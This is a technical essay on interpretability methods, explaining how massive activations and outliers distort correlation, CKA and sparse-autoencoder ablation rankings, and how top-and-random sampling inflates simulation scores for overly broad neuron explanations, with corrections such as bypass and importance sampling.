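Many researchers instead clip the data, replacing every value above some percentile with the value at that percentile. Suppose only five of 10,000 pictures show a lighthouse, and a unit has an activation of 5 on those five and 0 on the rest. Its correlation with the presence of a lighthouse is 1. Because the unit fires on only 0.05 percent of the pictures, the 99.9th percentile of its activations is 0. Clipping there sets all five activations to 0, which makes the correlation undefined (0/0, author's calculation). Deleting the inputs above the percentile has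 the same result.

Computing the percentile from only the nonzero activations stops clipping from setting the whole unit to zero, but it gives little protection against outliers. If one of the five activations were 500 instead of 5, the usual interpolation would put the 99th percentile at about 480, so clipping would barely change the outlier.

Clipping at a threshold computed from all units in a layer is often safer. It lowers every firing of an on-off unit to the same value, which leaves the unit's correlation unchanged. However, in an SAE that lets 64 of 8,192 features fire, more than 99 percent of all values are zero, so clipping at the layer's 99th percentile would set every feature to zero.

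### Massive activations in language models

Language models produce some activations far more than 100 standard deviations from the mean. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times its layer's median. In a middle layer of the 2023 model LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations on a short text were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

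On the first token, these two coordinates averaged 2,557 and −1,507. If they are uncorrelated on the other tokens, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, their correlation over a text of 4,096 tokens is −0.9997 (author's calculation). This correlation comes entirely from the first token, where both coordinates are extreme.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, which lowered average accuracy on five question sets from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did not lower accuracy, and replacing the massive activations with their own means left it at 69 percent. Accuracy evidently depends on having large values in those places, but depends little on their small variations from text to text. Ablation could therefore rank these coordinates at the top or the bottom, depending on the replacement value.

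The effect of mean ablation also depends on which positions the mean is taken over. The mean in this experiment came from the positions with massive activations. The larger coordinate's mean over all tokens of a long text would be only about 1, so ablating to that mean would be almost as destructive as ablating to zero.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the sudden appearance of massive activations to the normalisation and weights of a single layer, and finds that their direction stays stable afterwards. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that normalisation then turns the affected tokens into sparse, nearly constant vectors. This makes attention sinks possible, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their content. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* finds that a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block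 controls whether massive activations appear. It also disputes an earlier explanation from 2026, which it says holds for only a few models, so the mechanism is probably not settled.

### Dimensions that control similarity scores

Extreme coordinates also distort comparisons between whole activation vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For vectors with mean zero, it equals the Pearson correlation computed across coordinates instead of inputs, so one extreme coordinate affects it in the same way that one extreme input affects a correlation computed across inputs.

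*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to cosine similarity in four early language models. In the final layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The extreme coordinate is therefore 234 standard deviations from the mean of the others, and the one-outlier formula gives a cosine similarity of 0.986 for two otherwise unrelated tokens (author's calculation).

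That coordinate varied a lot. Had it been constant, it would have pushed all similarities towards 1 but largely preserved their order. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed it, the new similarities explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the old ones, so almost all the original differences in similarity between tokens came from that coordinate.

Yet zeroing the dominant coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the models' predictions. The experiment that made LLaMA2-7B collapse removed such values at the second layer, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel changed the last layers, where little of the network remains to use them. The dominant coordinates in the older models also had distinctive values on first tokens and full stops, so the two phenomena probably overlap.

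Researchers often compare whole layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one layer and every unit in the other, then scales the sum so that identical layers score 1. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Davari and colleagues showed in 2022 that moving a subset of points changes CKA, and that targeted changes can shift it arbitrarily without altering what the network does.

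Outliers on a few inputs can greatly change linear CKA. If one unit in a layer of 50 uncorrelated units, each with standard deviation 1, is raised by 50 on a random 2 percent of inputs, the CKA between the original and changed layers is 0.14 instead of 1. The network's output stays the same if the next layer ignores that unit. If two unrelated layers of this kind each have one unit raised by 50 on the same 2 percent of inputs, the CKA between them rises from 0 to 0.94 (author's calculation). These figures assume unlimited data, so correcting CKA for small sample size wouldn't help.

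*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a similar test, in which 98 percent of the points stay identical. It recommends measures based on the order of distances, because how much outliers can change such a measure depends on their proportion, not on how far they move.

### How one direction distorts ablation scores

SAE researchers often rank features by ablation, which measures effects more directly than correlation does. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations distort this ranking too. They trained several SAEs, each from a different random seed, on a middle layer of each of ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, two Llama models, two Gemma models and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each SAE had four times as many features as the layer has coordinates and let at most 64 features fire on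 a token.

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. In this analysis, massive activations caused PC1 to account for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. The table compares standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with SAEs trained by bypass, which removes PC1 from the input. A feature "recurs" if an SAE trained with another random seed has a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

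| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained variance, total | Unexplained variance outside PC1 | All live features that recur | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 that recur with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
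| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all the remaining error lies outside it. If PC1's share of the variance is w, the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B this factor is about 890, so an SAE that explains 99.96 percent of the total variance can leave about a third of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

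The top 50 in the table are the features whose ablation raises the model's prediction loss the most. One would expect important features to recur more often than others, but in seven of the ten models they recurred less often. (The Llama-3.1-8B figure rises to 56 percent if the ranking considers only the 1,500 most active features.)

#### Why the top features change from run to run

An SAE can reconstruct PC1 with one feature that points along it or with several features that point partly along it. Suppose a token's PC1 component is 100. Two features, each 60 degrees from PC1 on opposite sides, can both fire with an activation of 100. Each contributes 50 along PC1 and 87 perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect. The limit on the number of active features doesn't favour either solution.

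If a researcher ablates one of the two features, the reconstruction loses 50 along PC1 and gains a sideways signal of 87 that the ablated feature had been cancelling. The network never produced that sideways signal, but the researcher could mistake the damage for evidence that the feature matters. An SAE trained from another seed may learn a different sideways direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the features have a cosine similarity of 0.25 across runs and don't count as recurring (author's calculation, from the paper's construction).

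Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned features tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1 percent of its live features, and at most 2.6 percent of them recurred. To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan ablated only the sideways part of each top feature. This reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage in four strongly affected models.

Ablating all 50 features together gives a different result from ablating them one at a time. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing their entire contribution raised the loss by 5.7, removing only the parts along PC1 raised it by 4.4, and removing only the parts perpendicular to PC1 raised it by 2.0. So the model depends on the PC1 component that the features build together, but ablating single features mostly measures something else.

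Gradient measures had the same problem. In GPT-2, 12.5 percent of the top 50 features recurred under gradient times activation, and 7 percent under integrated gradients. Even in Gemma-2-9B, where 92 percent recurred under ablation to zero, only 16 percent recurred under gradient times activation. Bypass raised that to only 46.5 percent, so PC1 does not seem to fully explain the problem there.

The replacement value also matters. When the researchers left zeros alone and replaced each positive activation with another positive activation of the same feature, the share of top features that recurred in GPT-2 rose to 83 percent without any retraining. This is probably because massive activations are nearly constant, so the substitute roughly preserves the cancellation. The same method reached only 27.5 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

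#### How strong the evidence is

Across the ten models, the share of top features that recur has a Pearson correlation of −0.93 with PC1's share of the variance. This correlation depends on a few outlying models. Both Gemma models and Pythia-70M have much lower PC1 shares than the rest, and among six of the other seven models the correlation is −0.07 (author's calculation). Differences between layers of one model are more convincing evidence of this relationship. In Pythia-1.4B, 8 percent of the top features recurred in a middle layer, where PC1 accounted for 93 percent of the variance, and 96 percent recurred in the final layer, where it accounted for 11 percent.

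The strongest evidence comes from interventions such as bypass, which subtracts PC1 from the activations, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds PC1 back to the reconstruction. Bypass raised recurrence in every model that had the problem. It also lowered the error outside PC1 by 0.8 to 33.9 percent, although only Qwen-2.5-7B improved by more than 5 percent. On a massive activation, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features for PC1, and bypass frees those features for other content.

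Adding a penalty on the size of feature activations also worked. In the two-feature example, the activations add up to 200, whereas a single feature aligned with PC1 needs only 100, so the penalty discourages tiling. In GPT-2, the penalty raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, but 73 percent of the top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1. A ranking with high recurrence is stable, but it may still favour the dominant direction.

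Delisle and Tan tested whether the new rankings were more useful by editing five features from each top 50 to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are". In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, features from the standard ranking never succeeded, while those ranked with bypass succeeded 7, 38 and 2 percent of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 64 percent with or without bypass. Sentiment, topic and emotion classifiers trained on 20 features gained less than one percentage point on average from bypass.

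The size of the problem depends on the probe set. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens unusually common. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, they measured a PC1 share of 88 percent with texts of 128 tokens, 67 percent with 512 and 33 percent with 2,049. If the number of extreme tokens per text stays the same, applying the formula qk²/(1 + qk²) to the 88 percent figure predicts 64 and 31 percent for the longer texts (author's calculation). The problem also barely affects the public SAE collections Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, where the median error outside PC1 was only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total error.

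With bypass, only 44 to 68 percent of all live features recurred, so it does not make an SAE reproducible as a whole. In the vision model DINOv2, bypass lowered the unexplained variance outside PC1 only from 34.3 to 33.3 percent, and the share of recurring features fell from 29 to 17 percent.

### What each correction assumes

#### Leaving out the first token

This assumes that massive activations occur only on the first token. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance without it.

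| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without its start-of-text marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2, excluding the first position when ranking features raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 5.5 to 70 percent, with the same SAEs. Excluding it has almost no effect for Qwen-2.5-7B, and for Llama-3.1-8B it works only if the text begins with the usual marker. It can also make neurons that fire only at the start of a text look as if they never fire.

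#### Standardising dimensions

Standardising activations, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, does not change the Pearson correlation between two units, because the formula already does both. It can help with measures that combine many coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human judgements of word similarity, and standardising improved the agreement more than any other correction they tried. Subtracting only the mean, which Simon and colleagues do to address dead features, did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates still had far more variance than the rest.

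Standardising assumes that differences in scale carry no information and that the standard deviation describes typical tokens. Massive activations violate the second assumption. If one token in 4,096 lies 5,000 standard deviations from the mean, measured by the spread of the other tokens, the overall standard deviation becomes 78 times larger. Division then shrinks the coordinate's ordinary variation to about 1 percent of what it would be without the outlier (author's calculation), so any information the coordinate carries on other tokens almost disappears. Standardising also turns each firing of a rare unit into an extreme value.

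#### Clipping and filtering

Clipping each unit separately treats its largest values as errors, which they are least likely to be in a unit that rarely fires. Filtering whole tokens by the length of their activation vector is less risky, because a rare unit with an ordinary activation barely changes that length. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B that Delisle and Tan tested, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8 percent of tokens, because massive activations there are far larger than the rest. In a late layer, a cutoff of 20 removed nothing, while 5 and 10 still removed about 0.8 percent.

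Results from filtered data apply only to the tokens that remain. A GPT-2 SAE trained without the extreme tokens reconstructed ordinary ones slightly better than a standard SAE. But when Delisle and Tan replaced the model's activations with its reconstructions on all tokens, the prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Filtering is therefore better suited to computing correlations on ordinary tokens than to experiments that run the whole model.

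#### Removing the dominant component

This correction assumes that the direction with the most variance contains nothing relevant to the question. For an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude from the ranking any features that are partly aligned with PC1. Doing so removed 0.7 to 3.9 percent of live features in nine models, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 recurred. If a layer has no dominant direction, there is little to gain. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, bypass lowered recurrence among the top 50 from 96 to 92 percent.

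Both models' predictions still depend on PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing its value with the overall mean raised the prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the mean for the same token position left the loss at 2.60, so PC1 seems to carry little information beyond position in this model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position mean raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 also contains information specific to the text.

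Removing PC1 discards information that matters for some predictions but not others. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion were as accurate without PC1 as with it. Delisle and Tan also tried to predict surprisal, a measure of how low a probability the model gave the actual next token. The full activations explained 55 percent of the variance in surprisal, while the activations without PC1 explained only 19 percent. This is probably because PC1 marks the first token, where the model has almost nothing to base a prediction on.

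## Scoring explanations of neurons that rarely fire

Researchers who grade verbal explanations of neurons often add the inputs with the strongest activations to the test sample. This ensures that a rarely active neuron fires at least a few times, but it also gives high scores to explanations that are far too broad.

### Simulation scoring

The usual method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 first receives excerpts on which a neuron was strongly active, with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. A simulator, also GPT-4, then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test excerpts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

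Suppose the explanation is "words for precipitation" and the test text is "heavy rain fell today". If the true activations are 1, 6, 2 and 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 8, 0 and 0, the score is 0.95.

The course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a second score, which Bills and colleagues regarded as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's output probabilities move:

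$$\text{ablation score}=1-\frac{D(\text{simulated})}{D(\text{mean})}$$

D(simulated) is the average distance between the output with simulated activations and the normal output. D(mean) is the same distance when the neuron's mean activation replaces its actual activations. The score is 1 if the simulated activations reproduce the output exactly, and 0 if they do no better than the mean. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

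Random text is a poor test for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens contain no firings 94 percent of the time, and the correlation is then undefined. The simulator would have to process 200,000 tokens to cover an average of 20 firings. Doing this for all 307,200 neurons would take about 61 billion tokens (author's calculation). OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, already describes the procedure as "quite compute intensive".

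Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which combines the text that activates a neuron most strongly with randomly chosen text. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so there may be no short explanation that fits them on random text, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well their method would work if that problem were solved.

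Most explanations still scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, about 0.3 percent of the total. The average score in the tenth layer was 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched that layer for high-scoring directions instead of using single neurons, the average top-and-random score rose to 0.718. Since the search maximised the score, any bias in the score would also influence which directions it found.

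### How the sampling hides false positives

Suppose that an on-off unit fires on 0.2 percent of inputs, and that its explanation covers all of these inputs and an equal number on which the unit doesn't fire. On uniformly sampled inputs, the correlation between explanation and activation is 0.71, the highest possible for two binary variables with these frequencies. If the sample instead consists of 25 inputs on which the unit fires and 25 random ones, the expected number of false positives among the random inputs is only 25 × 0.002 = 0.05. About 95 percent of such samples contain no false positives, so their correlation is exactly 1. With one false positive, the correlation is still 0.96.

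The table covers even broader explanations. Its right-hand column gives the correlation in a very large sample that is half top activations and half random inputs (author's calculation).

| Explanation covers | Share of all inputs | Correlation, uniform sample | Correlation, top-and-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the firing inputs | 0.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as many | 0.4% | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| Ten times as many | 2% | 0.31 | 0.98 |
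| Fifty times as many | 10% | 0.13 | 0.91 |

Top-and-random sampling raises the unit's firing rate from 0.002 to about 0.5 in the data used to compute the correlation. This raises the scores of explanations that are too broad and lowers the scores of those that are too narrow. For example, an explanation that covers only half of the firing inputs has a correlation of 0.71 on a uniform sample but 0.58 on a top-and-random one.

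This could also make correlation a poor proxy for the ablation score. If adding a false activation disturbs the output as much as removing a real one, then for the explanation that covers twice as many inputs as it should, replacing the neuron's activations with simulated ones disturbs the output about as much over all inputs as replacing them with their mean. The ablation score is then close to 0 (author's calculation).

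Mixing two groups of inputs can also produce a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose a direction's activations average 10 throughout the top excerpts and 0 in the random ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A simulator that predicts 10 for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for every other token scores 0.98, although it explains none of the variation within either group (author's calculation). Something like this seems to have happened in a study of sparse coding that *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* summarises. Some directions stayed highly active across entire excerpts, and GPT-4's explanations separated those excerpts from random ones but did not explain the differences between tokens. The learned features beat all the alternatives on top excerpts alone and on random excerpts alone, but not on the two combined.

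Bills and colleagues knew that explanations could be too broad. Their list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing this and with discovering a "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a similar example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" would cover every case where the feature fires, but also many where it doesn't. EleutherAI considers simulation scoring biased towards such broad explanations.

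### Missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested this bias systematically. They expressed 18 metrics, including those used in 19 earlier studies, as functions of the same two lists, one of a unit's activations and one of labels showing whether a concept is present in each input. They then damaged the labels and checked whether each metric's score fell.

The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half, which imitates an explanation that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until their number roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too generic. To pass, a metric must have its score fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of units in both tests. This must hold for both real units and simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The real units came from eight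 settings with image and language models.

In a separate comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, such as the final-layer neurons of a classifier. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0. The table gives the results for real units.

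| Metric | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
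| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.09 |

Recall is the share of a unit's firings that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs on which the unit fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

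Only the first five metrics in the table passed. Recall can't fall when labels are added, because the explanation still covers every firing. Researchers often test an explanation by showing people a neuron's strongest inputs and asking whether the explanation fits them, which measures only recall. On this test, "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that fires on pets.

Top-and-random sampling, which used 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, made Pearson correlation fail where it otherwise passes, mainly on extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that oversampling strong activations makes the correlation behave more like recall, which agrees with the calculation above.

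#### Why Pearson correlation passes

Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. For simulated units that fire on more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. As the units fired more rarely, the change in the failing scores approached zero. The table below shows why, using an on-off unit and a perfect explanation whose labels we then double (author's calculation).

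| Firing rate p | Pearson | F1 | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

All four scores were 1 before the change. Doubling the number of positive labels creates false positives on a fraction p of inputs, so accuracy falls by exactly p. This drop is negligible for a rare concept because accuracy is mostly determined by inputs on which the unit is silent and the concept is absent. The AUC for predicting the unit's firings from the label (with ties counting half) falls by only about p/2.

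The false positives double the variance of the labels but barely change their covariance with the neuron's activations, so the Pearson correlation falls by a factor of about √2, to about 0.71, no matter how rare the concept is. Removing half of the positive labels halves both the covariance and the variance of the labels, which also gives a correlation of about 0.71. In that case, accuracy falls by p/2, where p is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept.

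Spearman correlation fails for much the same reason as accuracy. It depends largely on how the many inputs with low activations are ranked, even if the differences between their activations are meaningless.

Errors in real explanations may not be random. For example, someone who describes a dog detector as "animals" adds cats and horses, not arbitrary pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues also repeated the extra-labels test with real superclasses of each concept and got essentially the same results.

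The comparison on known concepts supports preferring Pearson correlation, but it doesn't cleanly separate the metrics that passed from those that failed. Precision failed the missing-labels test but still ranked the known concepts almost as well as F1 did. Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 may also be noise, because the top-and-random version used only 50 inputs per unit.

#### What a passing metric can still get wrong

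The tests corrupt the labels of units whose correct concept has enough examples for the corruption to be detectable. They don't check whether a score is based on enough firings, so they can't detect a perfect correlation that comes from a single firing.

The tests also don't involve outliers. Suppose a unit fires on 50 of 10,000 inputs, with an activation of 1 on 49 of them and 100 on the last. An explanation that covers all 50 has a correlation of only 0.21 with the activations, while one that covers just the extreme input has a correlation of 0.998, so removing 49 correct labels raises the score almost to its maximum. The missing-labels test would not reveal this, because it averages over random removals. If about half of the labels are removed, the score averages roughly 0.25 when the extreme input keeps its label and 0.05 when it doesn't, so the overall average is still below 0.21 (author's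 calculation).

Finally, the tests concern only the inputs that activate a unit, so they would give the same result even if the unit had no effect on the network's output.

### High scores and poor explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. The observational test treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

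Oikarinen and colleagues note that explanations with very high top-and-random correlations had relatively low F1 scores in this test, and they attribute this to the sampling. That is plausible, because the explanation that covers ten times too many inputs has a top-and-random correlation of 0.98 but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18 (author's calculation). However, an F1 score also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. The study generated some of its texts with a model, so its F1 scores may differ from those on ordinary text.

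In the second test, researchers intervened on the neurons to see whether they carry the concept's influence on the model's behaviour, and found little or no such influence. This failure differs from a low F1 score, because an explanation can correctly describe what activates a neuron even if other neurons compensate when a researcher changes it. But the result does mean that a high simulation score is no reason to expect that editing the neuron will change how the model handles the concept.

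Atkinson and Feucht also highlight the same study's criticism that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. A vague explanation leaves open what counts as a match, so part of its score may reflect the simulator's guesses.

Top activations can mislead people too. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly often seemed to share a simple concept, but that the apparent concept could change in a different dataset. The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets.

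The strongest activations are also only a small part of a neuron's activity. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues generated an explanation from the top 20 of 50,000 inputs. If a neuron fires on 1 percent of these inputs, the top 20 are only 4 percent of its firings.

### Sampling weaker activations and harder negatives

EleutherAI draws its test examples from each decile of a feature's activations and adds random texts on which the feature does not fire. The deciles must be computed only over inputs on which the feature fires. If a feature fires on 1 percent of inputs, nine of the ten deciles over the whole probe set would contain only zeros. Sampling from every decile exposes an explanation that fits only the strongest activations, such as "heavy snow" for a feature that also responds, more weakly, to other kinds of weather.

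EleutherAI also replaces simulation with an easier task called detection scoring. Given the explanation, a model classifies whether each whole passage activates the feature, instead of predicting a value for every token. This takes fewer tokens and works with smaller models. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise uses a scoring model to distinguish activating from non-activating texts.

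The result still depends on the proportion of activating texts in the test. Let t be the share of activating texts that the scorer recognises, and f the share of silent texts that it wrongly flags. If the feature fires on a fraction p of natural text, the scorer would flag a fraction c̄ = pt + (1 − p)f of it, and the correlation between its answers and the feature's firing would be (author's derivation)

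$$r=(t-f)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\bar c(1-\bar c)}}$$

Suppose a scorer correctly flags 90 percent of the examples where a feature fires (t = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5 percent of those where it doesn't (f = 0.05). It is then right on 92.5 percent of a balanced test. If the feature fires on only 0.2 percent of natural text (p = 0.002), the same explanation would have a correlation of 0.17 there.

The random silent texts have the same weakness as top-and-random sampling. If "stop" appears in 1 percent of texts, a test with 50 random silent texts has only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one that contains it. A researcher can instead search for hard negatives, which are texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, such as "the bus will stop here". A few of these are enough to show that "the word stop" is too broad. But because they are chosen to be difficult, the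 error rate on them is a poor estimate of how often the explanation would be wrong on ordinary text.

### Importance sampling and reweighting

It is possible to sample informative inputs more often and still estimate the correlation for the whole probe set, as long as the researcher knows each input's probability of selection. Let g_i be any quantity whose average over n inputs we want. We draw m inputs, with replacement, choosing input i with probability q_i each time, and divide each value by nq_i:

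$$\hat g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_{i_j}}{n\,q_{i_j}}$$

Here i_j is the input selected on draw j. The expected value of each term is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\cdot\frac{g_i}{n\,q_i}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i=\bar g$$

so the selection probabilities cancel, and the estimate is correct on average. This works only if every input with a nonzero g_i has some chance of selection. The price is in the variance:

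$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{1}{m}\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i^2}{q_i}-\bar g^2\right]$$

An input with a large g_i and a very small q_i contributes a lot to this sum. It rarely appears in the sample, but has a very large weight when it does.

Suppose that the probe set has 50,000 inputs, the unit fires on 100, and the explanation covers those and 100 others, which are false positives. If top-and-random sampling takes half of its draws from the firing inputs and half from the whole set, each firing input has a weight of 0.004 and each silent input a weight of 2. With 50 draws, 95 percent of samples contain no false positive, and the estimated correlation is 1. A sample with one false positive gives an estimate of about 0.21. The true value is 0.71 (author's calculation). Reweighting corrects the estimated frequencies on average, but it can't make the estimated correlation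 useful when samples rarely include a false positive.

#### Sampling for the correlation

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to make human evaluation affordable. Evaluating one explanation by asking people whether a concept is present in each of 50,000 images would cost about $600. A uniform sample is cheaper, but if the concept appears in one image in a thousand, 180 random images will contain no example of it 84 percent of the time (author's calculation).

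For a correlation, g_i is the product of the standardised activation and the standardised label. The variance is lowest when q_i is proportional to the absolute value of that product. The human labels are not known in advance, so the researchers estimate them with SigLIP, a model that judges how well a text matches an image. One draw in five comes from the uniform distribution instead, which gives every image a chance of selection and prevents any weight from exceeding 5. The researchers then use the same weights to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the human labels, and insert these estimates into the Pearson formula. Because this divides one estimate by another, the result is not exactly unbiased in a small sample, although the paper describes it as unbiased.

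The method needed about a thirteenth as many inputs as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported a 30-fold reduction. It also tested sampling by squared activation alone, which was worse than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

These results may not hold for units that are inactive on most inputs. The rule for choosing q_i minimises the variance only if the mean and standard deviation of the labels are already known, and false positives affect the correlation mainly through that standard deviation. For the on-off unit with 100 firings and 100 false positives, the rule assigns more than 99 percent of draws to the firings and about 0.2 percent to the false positives, no more than uniform sampling would. Even with the uniform draws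 added, a sample of 180 has a 70 percent chance of containing no false positives, in which case the estimated correlation is close to 1 (author's calculation).

The neurons in the study were less extreme than SAE features. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the researchers averaged each activation over the whole image, so it varies on most inputs. An image that contains the concept but has a middling activation therefore has a fairly large product and a good chance of being selected. For SAE features, it would be safer to reserve some draws for inputs that the explanation covers, whatever their activation. If the cheap model had correctly identified the 200 covered inputs and 60 of the 180 draws came from them, about 30 of those 60 would be false positives, and the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.03 (author's calculation).

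#### Noisy labels

Human error is a serious problem for rare concepts. The raters in *Beyond Top Activations* were wrong about 23 percent of the time. If a rater with that error rate labelled every image for a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, false positives would outnumber true positives by about 300 to 1. With t = 0.77 and f = 0.23, the formula for detection scores gives a perfect explanation a correlation of only 0.04 (author's calculation).

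The researchers therefore use Bayes' rule to combine several ratings, starting from a prior probability that the concept is present and updating it with each rating. At an error rate of 23 percent, three positive ratings raise a prior of 5 percent to 66 percent. This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three. Together with importance sampling, it lowered the cost by a factor of about 40, to $2.16 per explanation.

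The prior can also come from SigLIP. This gave the most accurate results in the validation experiments, but SigLIP's estimate can then outweigh the human ratings. With a prior of 0.001, the lowest the 2025 version allowed, three positive ratings raise the probability to only 3.6 percent (author's calculation).

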